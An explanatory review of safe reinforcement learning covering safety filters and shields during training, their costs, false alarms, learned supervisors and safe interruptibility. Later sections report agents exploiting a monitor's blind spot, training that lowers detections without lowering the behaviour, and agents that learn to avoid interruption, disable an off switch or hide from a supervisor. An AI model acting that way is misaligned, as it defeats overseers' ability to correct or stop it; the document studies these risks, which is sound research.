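Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it in the real world without the filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It climbed steps 30 cm high, while a robot trained without either measure caught its feet on them. These demonstrations show that the learned behaviour can transfer to a real machine, but the researchers don't give a failure rate.

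*BarrierFormer* (2026) also trains with a filter and a penalty, using its own implementation of CBF-RL, but it leaves the filter on when the trained robot runs.

### Fading the supervisor out

A designer can reduce the supervisor's influence gradually during training instead of removing it all at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the supervisor with a probability that falls over time. When the supervisor is off, the agent can carry out an unsafe action and receive a negative reward for it. If the supervisor is applied with a probability of 90%, an agent that proposes 20 unsafe actions carries out two of them on average.

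This gives the agent the experience that the supervised Snake players lacked, including experience of the states that follow a mistake. It also gives up the main benefit of supervision, because it lets some of the harm happen. The proposal is therefore meant for cases where the supervisor is too cautious and an occasional violation is unfortunate but not dangerous. For a physical machine, the designer could first fade out the supervisor in simulation, if the simulator is accurate enough.

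An agent that keeps learning after the supervisor is removed can also forget what the penalties taught it, as the Pong agent did once it stopped receiving them. Such a lapse leads to harm when no supervisor is there to block the action and penalise the agent again. Freezing the policy prevents further forgetting and gives engineers a fixed agent to test. Even then, 1,000 independent runs without a failure, as in the pendulum experiment, are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

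## What does supervision during training cost or save?

A supervisor affects how often the agent breaks a safety limit while it learns, how many interactions with the environment it needs, how much computing time each interaction takes, and how well the final policy performs. An improvement in one is weak evidence about the others. The table shows all four for the simulated drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. In the table, supervised training uses the filter, a correction penalty with a weight of 1, and safe starting states.

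| Quantity | Ordinary training | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps outside the limits | 83% | 0.2% |
| Interactions needed to pass a return of 200 | 2.5 times as many | Baseline |
| Time per training step | 2.3 ms | 11.6 ms |
| Final return with the filter on | 200 | 214 |

The supervised drone still broke a limit on 0.2% of steps because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits so that the filter would always find a plan.

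### Why blocking can save interactions

An agent that crashes early in every run learns little about its task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues describe a grid world where a robot with unreliable movements must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A robot that acts at random crashes after about 12 steps. With a supervisor, the robot, still acting at random, cannot crash and reaches the goal after about 47 steps. The training data therefore includes the reward for reaching the goal from the start.

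They also sketch an environment with three regions. One always leads to the goal, one is a harmless dead end, and one sometimes leads to harm. An agent that chooses at random spends a third of its runs in the useful region. A supervisor that only prevents harm raises that share to half. Carr and colleagues also block actions that lead to a dead end, so every run goes to the useful region.

Supervision saves little if the agent would rarely have got into trouble without it. In another of their tasks, a robot must reach a goal while evading a pursuer. The supervisor raises a random agent's success rate from about 1% to 8%, but it hardly speeds up learning. It often blocks none of the robot's actions, and many of the collisions it prevents were very unlikely anyway.

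### Why blocking can waste interactions

An agent may propose a forbidden action many times before it learns the rule. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) criticises the practice of zeroing the reward for forbidden actions, because the learning algorithm then treats a fixed rule like a noisy reward. A block penalty has the same weakness. If Q-learning moves its estimate a tenth of the way to the new target at each update, it needs 22 updates to absorb 90% of the penalty, whereas an agent that could store the rule itself would need to see it only once.

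Interventions also take time away from the task. In the rover study, the backup controller drove for about 5% of the steps. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff write in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that sudden braking can be uncomfortable for people nearby and hard on the robot, which also needs time to recover from a full stop.

The agent gets no experience of the states the supervisor keeps it out of. This handicapped the Snake players once their supervisor was removed, and it also reduces the agent's reward if the supervisor blocks the best safe route.

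### Which parts of the drone's training helped

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained drones with every combination of three changes to ordinary PPO, using five random seeds for each:

- **Filtering actions** reduced violations during training to nearly zero, especially in combination with safe starting states.
- **Penalising corrections** reduced violations, made the flight smoother and raised the return, although these effects depend on the penalty's weight.
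- **Safe starting states** made learning much faster and raised the final return.

The combination of all three had the highest return, the fastest learning and the fewest violations. Safe starting states take the least computing time of the three, because the filter runs only at the start of an episode instead of at all 250 steps. In a simulator, where a crash does no damage, a designer could use safe starting states alone and keep much of the speed of ordinary training.

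The final tests also began in states that the filter had certified as safe. This favours drones that trained from such states, because the others spent part of their training in situations from which no controller could have recovered.

### When the filter pays for itself

Let c be the time an ordinary training step takes, f the time that supervision adds to it, and k the factor by which supervision reduces the number of steps. Supervised training finishes sooner if c + f is less than kc, which means

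c > f/(k − 1)

For the drone, f is 11.6 − 2.3 = 9.3 ms and k is 2.5, so supervision saves time if an ordinary step takes more than 6.2 ms. An ordinary step in the simulator takes only 2.3 ms, so supervised training took about twice as long to pass a return of 200, despite using fewer steps.

The effect of supervision on training time depends on the target performance. Supervised training quickly produces a reasonable controller, but the last improvements come more slowly. Drones trained with the filter and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed. With k = 10, the threshold drops to about 1 ms, and supervised training takes half as long even in the simulator.

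On a real drone that receives 50 commands a second, each step lasts 20 ms regardless of computer speed. If the filter finishes its calculation within that time, supervision cuts flying time by the full factor of 2.5. The advantage is smaller against better-tuned drones with no filter. The fastest-learning of these, which received a small penalty for violations, needed 1.8 times as many steps as the fastest supervised drones. The threshold is then 13.5 ms, still below the real drone's 20 ms step.

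The time a filter adds also depends on its type. The drone's filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. *FAITH* uses a neural network to correct actions, and in its tests a search through 1,025 candidate actions took 18 times as long. If the drone's filter were 18 times faster, it would add only about 0.5 ms, and supervised training would save time in the simulator too. However, a learned filter lacks the guarantee that the drone's filter provides.

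### Flights with the real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the controllers for the real Crazyflie flights in a more detailed simulator, which also runs the drone's internal software. A step there took 14.4 ms without supervision and 16.4 ms with it, so supervision saves time overall if it reduces the number of steps by more than about an eighth.

The table compares two of the supervised controllers from the earlier flights with two that trained without a filter. The violation column refers to the simulated training.

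| Training | Training steps outside the limits | Return on the real drone | Rate of change of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48% | 264 | 237 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty of 1 | 14% | 312 | 144 |
| Supervised, weight 1 | 6% | 316 | 200 |
| Supervised, weight 10 | 3% | 306 | 154 |

Supervised training raised the return by 20% over ordinary training, but by only 1.5% over ordinary training with a violation penalty. The penalty without the filter also gave the smoothest flight, and for this simpler task it was almost enough to produce a good controller. The filter's clearer advantage was that it reduced violations during training, although it did not eliminate them. The simulator randomly varied the drone's physics and added noise, and the filter allowed for most of the model errors the researchers had measured, but not the largest ones.

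No learning took place on the real drone. The flights show that the trained controllers work outside the simulator, but the saving in real flying time has only been calculated.

### Two tasks for a simulated car

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests its theorem on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tasks. In the Circle task, the car earns rewards for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. In the Goal task, it must reach a fixed point without touching the wall or four pillars. Oh and colleagues trained SAC agents for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, using five random seeds for each method. Episodes ended at the first violation for agents without a supervisor.

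The supervisor that simulates each proposed action prevented every violation. The one that relies on a network's safety score did not, but it allowed fewer violations than occurred without a supervisor. The simulating supervisor also made learning much faster and raised the final return on the Circle task, but it made little difference to either on Goal.

Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks' layouts. On Circle, an agent that tries to go faster is more likely to hit the wall, so unsupervised agents waste many attempts. On Goal, the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway, so there are fewer bad attempts to prevent.

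The supervised agent earned a higher return on Circle, but the unsupervised agent could have driven in the same safe way and earned the same reward, so it must have stopped learning before it reached its best. The comparison also counts only the steps used to learn the task. Training the supervisor's own network took further simulated experience, and checking one proposal can take up to 100 simulated steps. A designer can train the supervisor once and use it for many tasks, as long as the car and the hazards stay the same.

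*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests a supervisor in a chase game, where an agent must reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. Averaged over five runs, agents with a supervisor learned the task quickly, while agents without one kept getting caught and earned little reward throughout training. The supervisor's calculation ran once, before training, but the current software can do it only for small state spaces.

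### The price of an over-strict supervisor

Training cannot recover a good route that the supervisor always blocks. *FAITH* includes a test whose best result is known exactly. A point accelerates along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 2 units away. The best safe policy moves outwards and brakes just in time to stop at the limit, which gives an average return of −219.37.

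PPO agents trained with an exact safety filter reached a return of −219.40, as the theorem of Oh and colleagues would suggest. With a simplified filter that ignores the limit on acceleration, PPO reached only −241.39. A looser setting of the simplified filter raised the return to −187, but every run with that setting was unsafe.

The same trade-off appeared with a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk at a commanded speed and stay out of protected areas. The simplified filter treats the robot as a disc that can change its velocity instantly. The table shows the results of 4,096 runs per controller.

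| Controller | Safe runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.4% | 2,428 |
| Simplified filter, strictest | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Simplified filter, strict | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Simplified filter, moderate | 99.7% | 2,362 |
| Simplified filter, loose | 94.8% | 2,373 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

Moving from the moderate to the strict setting prevented about ten more unsafe runs out of 4,096 and reduced the return by 8%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. FAITH matched the safety of the strictest filter while keeping 97% of the unfiltered return. Part of its advantage may come from training, because FAITH's walking policy was trained with its filter, while the simplified filters corrected a policy trained without them.

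FAITH still faced the trade-off when the simulated robot was pushed at the start of each run. Its average return was 80, compared with 116 for the strictest simplified filter, because the robot gave up its balance to fall away from the protected area. FAITH was safe in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the filter, a difference that could be due to chance.

A supervisor may also be too strict because it has too little data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate an unknown environment's transition probabilities from samples and assume the worst values consistent with those samples. Suppose the model has 10,000 transitions and all the estimates must hold together with 95% confidence. If an action has never led to a crash in 10 trials, the supervisor must still allow for a crash probability of about 72%. After 1,000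 crash-free trials the figure is 1.3%, and after 20,000 it is 0.06%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With the fewest samples, they sometimes could not construct a supervisor that met the safety requirement. With slightly more, the agents were safe but got lower returns than they could have. As the number of samples increased, the return approached that achieved under a supervisor with the true probabilities. A supervisor that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often led to higher returns when samples were few, but it frequently failed to meet the safety requirement.

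Building the supervisor can require many samples before the agent starts learning its task. At 1,000 samples for each combination of state and action, an environment with 1,000 states and four actions would need 4 million. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew their samples from a simulator. Updating the supervisor from the agent's own experience spreads the sampling over training, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this creates a trade-off between safety and exploration.

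An overly strict safety filter does the most damage where rewards are high, so *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains its filter more often on states from high-return runs.

### Reducing the number of interventions

Most supervisors either leave an action alone or override it. Cao and colleagues observe that researchers have paid little attention to how supervisors should intervene. Thumm and colleagues show that earlier and gentler interventions can replace many emergency stops.

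In Thumm and colleagues' system, the agent chooses a movement that lasts several control steps. The supervisor checks each step, so it may accept the beginning of a movement and then brake hard in the middle. To avoid this, the system also checks the whole movement, followed by a stop, before it starts. If the movement might trigger an emergency stop, the system tries random alternatives until one passes, or shortens the movement so that it ends before the obstacle.

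One experiment used a simulated robot arm that reaches for targets next to a moving person. With the ordinary supervisor, the arm made an emergency stop on 2.5% of the agent's steps. Sampling random alternatives or shortening the movements each reduced this to about 0.25%, or from ten stops to one in a full 400-step run. The random alternatives did not reduce performance, and the shortened movements reduced it only slightly. In four navigation tasks, shortening the movements worked much better, because random sampling often failed to find an acceptable alternative.

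Two other remedies did worse. On one navigation task, a fixed penalty either had no effect or made the agent avoid the supervisor but perform worse on the task. A method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier failed to learn a good policy for the robot arm, even after extensive tuning.

The figures include emergency stops but not the early corrections that prevented other stops. They show that the arm moved more smoothly, but an agent whose movements are silently shortened may still propose as many unsafe movements as before.

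Designers can also train the supervisor to interfere less. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises its filter for the squared size of each correction and gives it a bonus for leaving an action almost unchanged. If the supervisor will stay in place after training, the agent can also learn to work with it. On a version of the Circle task, FAITH's agents averaged a return of 19.2 when they trained with the filter's effects and 9.0 when they did not.

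Aiming for the fewest possible interventions during training may reduce the reward an agent earns. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) tested target rates for teacher intervention of 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1% in a simulated driving task. All four led to few safety violations in the end, and the agent trained at 5% earned the most reward.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

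A robot with limited sensors may be unable to determine exactly where it is. Carr and colleagues give the supervisor a list of all the states the robot could be in, given everything it has observed and done. The supervisor allows an action only if it is safe from every state on the list. The supervisor requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

The experiments used six grid worlds and REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm. The table shows the average number of runs with a violation across the six tasks, both out of 5,000 training runs and in tests afterwards. In the last two rows, the supervisor was fully active for the first 1,000 training runs.

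| Supervisor | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The supervised agents also learned faster in most of the tasks. Giving an agent the list of possible states without blocking any actions also helped, but less. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, even the unsupervised ones quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks. Much of the supervisor's benefit in these experiments therefore depended on how hard it was to learn with limited sensors.

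A supervisor that keeps a list of possible states can be far too strict. If a camera system might misread any position as any other, however rarely, the supervisor can never rule out a position, and hardly any action is safe from all of them. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested the method of Carr and colleagues on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The supervisor could not guarantee safety in any situation. In an obstacle task, it almost always reached a point where it allowed no action.

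Scarbro and Mangal instead use labelled data to estimate how often the perception system makes each error. Their supervisor allows an action only if, under every estimate that fits the data, the probability that the action is safe meets a chosen threshold. In their example, the probability that the system is in state 1 is between 54% and 87%, based on the data. If an action is safe only in state 1, the supervisor allows it at a threshold of 50% but blocks it at 60%, even though the true probability may be as high as 87%. More labelled data would narrow the range.

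This supervisor blocks fewer actions but takes much more computation, and it became impractical on the largest task tested. A faster version based on random sampling could handle larger problems, but without the same guarantee.

Tracking lists of possible states can be hard to compute, since 20 positions that look alike give more than a million possible lists. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the number manageable by splitting the supervisor into smaller ones that each track a limited number of states. Memory can be a constraint even when the agent sees everything. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) builds supervisors that use the run so far to allow more actions with the same safety guarantee, but they may have to store large sets of histories and the actions allowed after each.

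## What does the agent learn when the supervisor is wrong?

The penalty depends on whether the supervisor blocks an action, not on whether the action is harmful. If the supervisor blocks a harmless action, the agent learns to avoid it. If the supervisor lets a harmful action through, the agent receives no penalty and can learn to stop only from the ordinary reward.

### False alarms

Suppose a good action is worth 10 to the agent and the best alternative is worth 8. Now and then a faulty sensor reading makes the supervisor block the good action and execute a replacement worth 7, and the agent receives a block penalty of 20. If this happens with probability f, the good action is worth

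(1 − f) × 10 + f × (7 − 20) = 10 − 23f

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the good action is still worth 8.85, so the agent keeps choosing it. At 10%, the action is worth only 7.7, so the agent switches to the alternative.

That switch loses real reward. Without the penalty, the good action still earns 9.7 on average at a 10% false-alarm rate, 1.7 more than the alternative. The agent cannot avoid the penalty by proposing the replacement itself, because it doesn't know when the sensor will fail.

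While a supervisor blocks the good action every time, the agent is right to choose the alternative, because proposing the good action only ever brings the replacement. But the agent still prefers the alternative after engineers correct the supervisor, because its estimate for the good action is −13. Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 needs 24 successful tries to raise that estimate above 8, which takes about 960 visits if the agent picks the action at random on one visit in 40. Once the agent stops proposing the action, it also stops triggering the false alarms that could show engineers the supervisor's error.

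### Missed harms

Now suppose the agent can also take a harmful shortcut, which is worth 12 because the reward function leaves out the harm. If the supervisor catches the shortcut with probability d, its expected value is 12 − 25d. It beats the good action only if the supervisor catches it less than 8% of the time. A large penalty can therefore make up for a supervisor that often misses, provided the misses are random.

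| Block penalty | False-alarm rate above which the agent abandons the good action | Detection rate needed to deter the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 8% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Raising the penalty deters more harm but also makes the agent give up good actions after fewer false alarms.

No penalty helps if the supervisor always misses the same thing. If there are 100 kinds of harmful shortcut, and the supervisor always catches 99 of them but never the last, it would score 99% on a test with equal numbers of each. But the agent is penalised for those 99 kinds and settles on the one that remains, so the supervisor then catches none of its harmful actions. The Road Runner agent did much the same when it found a corner where its classifier did not block its death. In general, training against a monitor can reduce detections without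 reducing the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

A supervisor that doesn't look far enough ahead has this kind of blind spot. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a test in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky but more rewarding one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. When the supervisor looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and came to harm in 40% of episodes. When it looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and never came to harm, but its average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

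### Supervisors that learn during training

Designers can let the supervisor correct its errors by learning alongside the agent. Convergence proofs for a fixed supervisor then no longer apply directly, and stored training tuples that pair a proposed action with a penalty go out of date because they record the old supervisor's decisions. Tuples with the executed action stay valid because they describe the environment itself.

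Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, use a supervisor that is just a table of past mistakes. When an agent takes a catastrophic action, the system stores the state and the action, and the agent can never take that action in that state again. If the labels are right, the table never blocks a safe action. However, each entry is added only after a catastrophe, whereas in the similar scheme of Abel and colleagues, a person blocks the action before it happens.

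Shperberg and colleagues tested this method, ShieldPPO, in a grid world where lava occasionally covers some tiles. The agent loses 1,000 points for stepping into lava and gains 10 for reaching the goal. ShieldPPO was the only algorithm tested that found the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. Ordinary PPO mostly learned to stand still, and they suspect this was because it met the same large penalties so often. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

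The table can only grow, so in a finite environment it must eventually stop growing. The supervisor is fixed from then on and the usual convergence proofs apply again, although nobody can be sure that the last rare mistake has already happened.

The method must also identify which action was the mistake. If a car takes an icy bend too fast and slides into a wall, the mistake came several steps before the crash. A table that stored the last action before the crash would block an action that no longer matters and still allow the real mistake. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backwards to find the point of no return, or asking experts, as investigators do after aircraft accidents. A table is also useless for continuous states, because the agent almost never meets the same state twice. A neural network can generalise to similar states, but it may raise false alarms and let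 the agent repeat old mistakes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) trains such a network. Its method, ADVICE, first lets the agent run without a supervisor for 1,000 episodes and labels some of its actions as safe or unsafe based on what followed. The network learns to place similar cases close together. When the agent proposes an action, the supervisor finds the five nearest labelled cases and accepts the action if at least K of them are safe. K starts at 4. If the supervisor blocks the action, it executes the passing alternative with the highest estimated value. If no alternative passes, it executes the original action anyway.

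On simulated navigation tasks, ADVICE reduced violations by about half compared with other methods that need no prior knowledge of the environment. Its agents took longer routes and earned less reward, but the gap nearly closed when episodes could last twice as long. Because the method begins with 1,000 unsupervised episodes, it is unsuitable where a single accident is serious, unless the supervisor is obtained another way. In one test, a supervisor trained on one type of obstacle course cut violations by more than half on another.

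ADVICE adjusts K after each episode by comparing the share of violations in the last three episodes with the share q in the last 25. K rises by one, up to 5, if the recent share is more than one standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)), above q, and falls by one, down to 3, if it is more than one standard deviation below q.

This rule raises K more easily than it lowers it. If the only violation in the last 25 episodes happened recently, q is 0.04 and the recent share is 0.33, which is enough to raise K. To lower K, the recent share must be below q − √(q(1 − q)), which is negative unless q is above 0.5. A fairly safe agent therefore cannot make the supervisor more permissive again, however well it behaves. K will tend to stay at 5, so the supervisor will be strict and almost fixed. Bethell and colleagues prove that adjusting K loses less reward in the long run than keeping it constant, but their result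 relies on K approaching its best value, which may not happen under this rule.

Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use reinforcement learning to train the supervisor as well. The supervisor is a predictive controller for a wheeled robot. It tries to stay close to the agent's proposal and to keep away from the four nearest obstacles, and a second learning agent sets the weights of these aims. The second agent receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck. On all other steps its reward is

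−(distance to the nearest obstacle) × (size of the correction)²

The second agent loses 0.5 points for a correction of 0.5 when the nearest obstacle is 2 m away, but only 0.05 points when the obstacle is 0.2 m away. This penalises the agent for false alarms in open space. The agent that drives the robot receives no penalty for collisions.

In three simulated environments, this system had almost no collisions during training, while some alternatives had up to 200. A predictive supervisor with fixed, strict limits had none, but its agents reached the fewest goals in the two harder environments. Dawood and colleagues rank the methods by goals reached per collision and count zero collisions as one, which favours their own supervisor over the one with no collisions.

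Each of the two learning agents is part of the other's environment, and Dawood and colleagues do not prove that the agents will converge together. But they train the second agent more often than the first and reduce its learning rate over time. Both steps reduced collisions in their tests, and the falling learning rate makes the supervisor change less as training goes on.

### A supervisor that prevents its own correction

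*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds the supervisor from a model that improves during training. The engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The system counts what happens after each action, estimates a range for each probability, and recomputes the supervisor every 1,000 episodes.

If the data suggest that an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to harm, and the limit is 20%, the designer has to decide which end of the range the supervisor uses. A robust supervisor uses 30% and blocks the action, whereas an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it.

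A robust supervisor can make an error permanent, because it blocks actions it has too little data about, and blocking them prevents the agent from collecting more. The supervisor's estimates converge to the true probabilities only if the agent keeps trying every action, so training may converge while the supervisor is still wrong. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, robust supervisors did not produce the safest agents. The agent found a mediocre route early, and the supervisor came to accept it because it had plenty of data about it. The agent then had to stay on that route even if a safer one existed.

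To escape this trap, the agent takes a random action on 5% of its steps, and the supervisor does not check those actions. In two of the five test environments, agents without these unchecked actions missed better routes. Like fading the supervisor out, this method suits only tasks where occasional accidents are acceptable.

Each update can also lower the agent's reward. After the first update, reward dropped in three environments because the agent "effectively experiences a different environment", then recovered as the agent adapted. The table shows how the interval between updates affected the final policy, with the average reward first and the probability of harm in an episode in brackets.

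| Episodes between updates | Avoiding an aircraft | Passing a predator | Avoiding sinkholes | Flying near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 (12.9%) | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 1,000 | 14.89 (8.3%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 14.72 (7.0%) | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

More frequent corrections did not reliably make the agent safer. In the first three tasks, updating every 250 episodes produced a less safe final policy than updating every 2,000. Near the gravity well, the more frequent updates produced a safer policy, but it earned much less reward.

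### Which guarantees survive an uncertain model?

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a supervisor that assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data. They prove that if the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges, every policy the supervisor permits meets the safety requirement, both during training and afterwards. If the ranges are right with 95% confidence, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence too, however wide the ranges are.

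The performance guarantee weakens much faster. The limit on how much reward the agent can lose includes the terms

γᵀ + Tη/(κ + Tη)

where η is the largest error in the learned model, κ is the margin by which some policy exceeds the required safety, and T is whichever number of steps gives the lowest total. The result is a fraction of the whole range of possible returns. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.05, an error of 0.001 allows a loss of about 90% of that range, which guarantees almost nothing. An error of 0.00001 allows about 9%. Two further error terms can only make these figures worse.

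Engineers also cannot prove from samples alone that an action never leads to a crash. To prove it, they must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition.

Even an exact model doesn't prevent all false alarms if the task permits some risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that no supervisor of the usual kind can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every sufficiently safe agent alone. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50%. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both is certain to die. The supervisor sees only what the agent does in the room it has reached, so it can't distinguish these agents. To enforce the limit, it has to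 block the fatal action in at least one room, even for an agent that would take it only there and is therefore within the limit.

A popular type of probabilistic supervisor avoids such interference by blocking an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. This rule doesn't guarantee any limit on the total risk, because small risks add up. An extra risk of 1% on each of 100 steps comes to about 63% in total.

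Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by designing a supervisor that requires more information from the agent. With every action, the agent also divides its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. In the example, it could assign all the risk to the first room and none to the second before it knows which room it will enter. The supervisor can then allow the fatal action in the first room and block it in the second.

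Guarantees are harder to keep when the supervisor is updated from the agent's own data. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) compute a set of states in which the system can remain with high probability. Their basic guarantee covers a set the designer fixed before looking at the data. An algorithm that searches the same data for a safe set may pick an unsafe one that passes the safety check by luck. If 20 unsafe sets each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

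Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use the agent's experience only to suggest a larger set. They certify that set with fresh data, which the agent never learns from, and keep the old supervisor until the new one passes. This requires extra interactions, and the chance of an error still grows with each update. With 95% confidence in each of ten updates, the guaranteed confidence in all ten together is only 50%. The guarantee also covers a limited number of steps. A system that stays in the set with 99% probability on each step has only a 37% chance of staying there for 100 steps.

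### The case against learning from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) argue in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that interruptions should not influence what an agent learns. They define an interruption as a person pressing a button that makes the agent follow a different policy for a while, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. They assume the designer has already given the agent a correct reward function, in which case interruptions can only distort the task.

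In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the task, carrying boxes is worth only 0.5 on average, so it stays indoors. The owner wanted the boxes carried in and did not mean the shutdowns as criticism.

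An agent that takes interruptions into account may also learn to avoid places where people can stop it. Orseau and Armstrong show this with a small example, using a discount factor of 0.5. One plan earns 1 on every step, for a total of 2 if uninterrupted, but leads through a state where a person may force an action that earns nothing. Another plan earns 0.9 on every step, for a total of 1.8, and nobody interrupts it. If the interruption takes effect at least half the time, the first plan is worth at most 1.75, and the agent chooses the second.

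A safely interruptible agent is one that, even after many interruptions, comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the same aim to several agents learning together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's note *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents safe interruptibility as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that do not resist correction.

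### Which algorithms ignore the supervisor?

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, while SARSA needs a simple change to become so. The difference comes from how each algorithm values the next state. Suppose the agent's preferred action there is worth 10, a forced stop is worth 4, and a person forces the stop half of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning uses the best action and values the route to that state at 9. SARSA uses the action actually carried out, including forced stops, and values the route at 6.3 on average. If a detour around the supervised area is worth 8, only the SARSA agent takes it.

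The proof requires Q-learning to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the interruptions must sometimes fail. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the chance of failure on the nth visit to a state is 1/√n. If a person presses the button on each of 10,000 visits, the interruption fails about 199 times. The failures become rarer over time, and a smaller constant in the schedule would reduce them further, but they never stop completely. This is unacceptable for a supervisor that must prevent irreversible harm. But if the supervisor blocks an action every time, safe-action tuples never update that action's value, as in the example with "go" and "brake".

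*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, including supervisors, worn motors and errors from compressing a neural network. It compares four methods.

| Method | How it values what comes next | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best available action | Ignores them |
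| Virtual SARSA | By an action drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
| Ordinary SARSA | By the action that reached the environment | May avoid states where they occur |
| Evolution strategies | Not at all, since only the total reward counts | May avoid such states and may also adapt its proposals to avoid triggering them |

Evolution strategies generate many variants of a policy and favour those that get the most reward. An agent trained this way could learn to disable its off switch, hide from the supervisor, or look harmless to a supervisor that inspects the policy itself. Langlois and Everitt show that Q-learning and virtual SARSA create no incentive for any of these behaviours.

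Earlier researchers had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns off-policy or on-policy. Virtual SARSA is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores the supervisor. Ordinary SARSA's equations may also have no solution, so it may have no stable policy to converge to.

These results hold when the algorithm records the executed action in the learning tuple, in which case Q-learning ignores the supervisor. If the algorithm records the proposed action instead, Q-learning treats the supervisor as part of the environment and adapts to it.

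### When each aim is right

Langlois and Everitt recommend that the agent ignore the supervisor when it acts only during training. If a safety driver keeps a car on the road while it learns, the car should not come to rely on the driver. When an agent can damage itself, they recommend that it take changes to its own actions into account, because a robot that ignores them will not learn to avoid wearing out its motors.

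For safety blocks, the choice depends on whether the designer trusts the reward or the supervisor more. An agent that ignores blocks is unaffected by false alarms, so in the opening example it would still value the good action at 10. But it would also still value the harmful shortcut at 12 and would take it as soon as the supervisor was off. Orseau and Armstrong exclude this case by assuming a correct reward function. Engineers often add a supervisor because they cannot make that assumption, and the block penalty then supplies information about harm that the reward leaves out.

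An agent cannot both learn from a block and leave its policy unchanged by it, but it can treat different blocks differently. The warehouse owner could penalise the robot when the supervisor stops it from hitting a shelf, and use Q-learning with executed actions and no penalty when someone carries it in from the rain. The supervisor would have to report the reason for each stop. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the data is likely to introduce its own bias.

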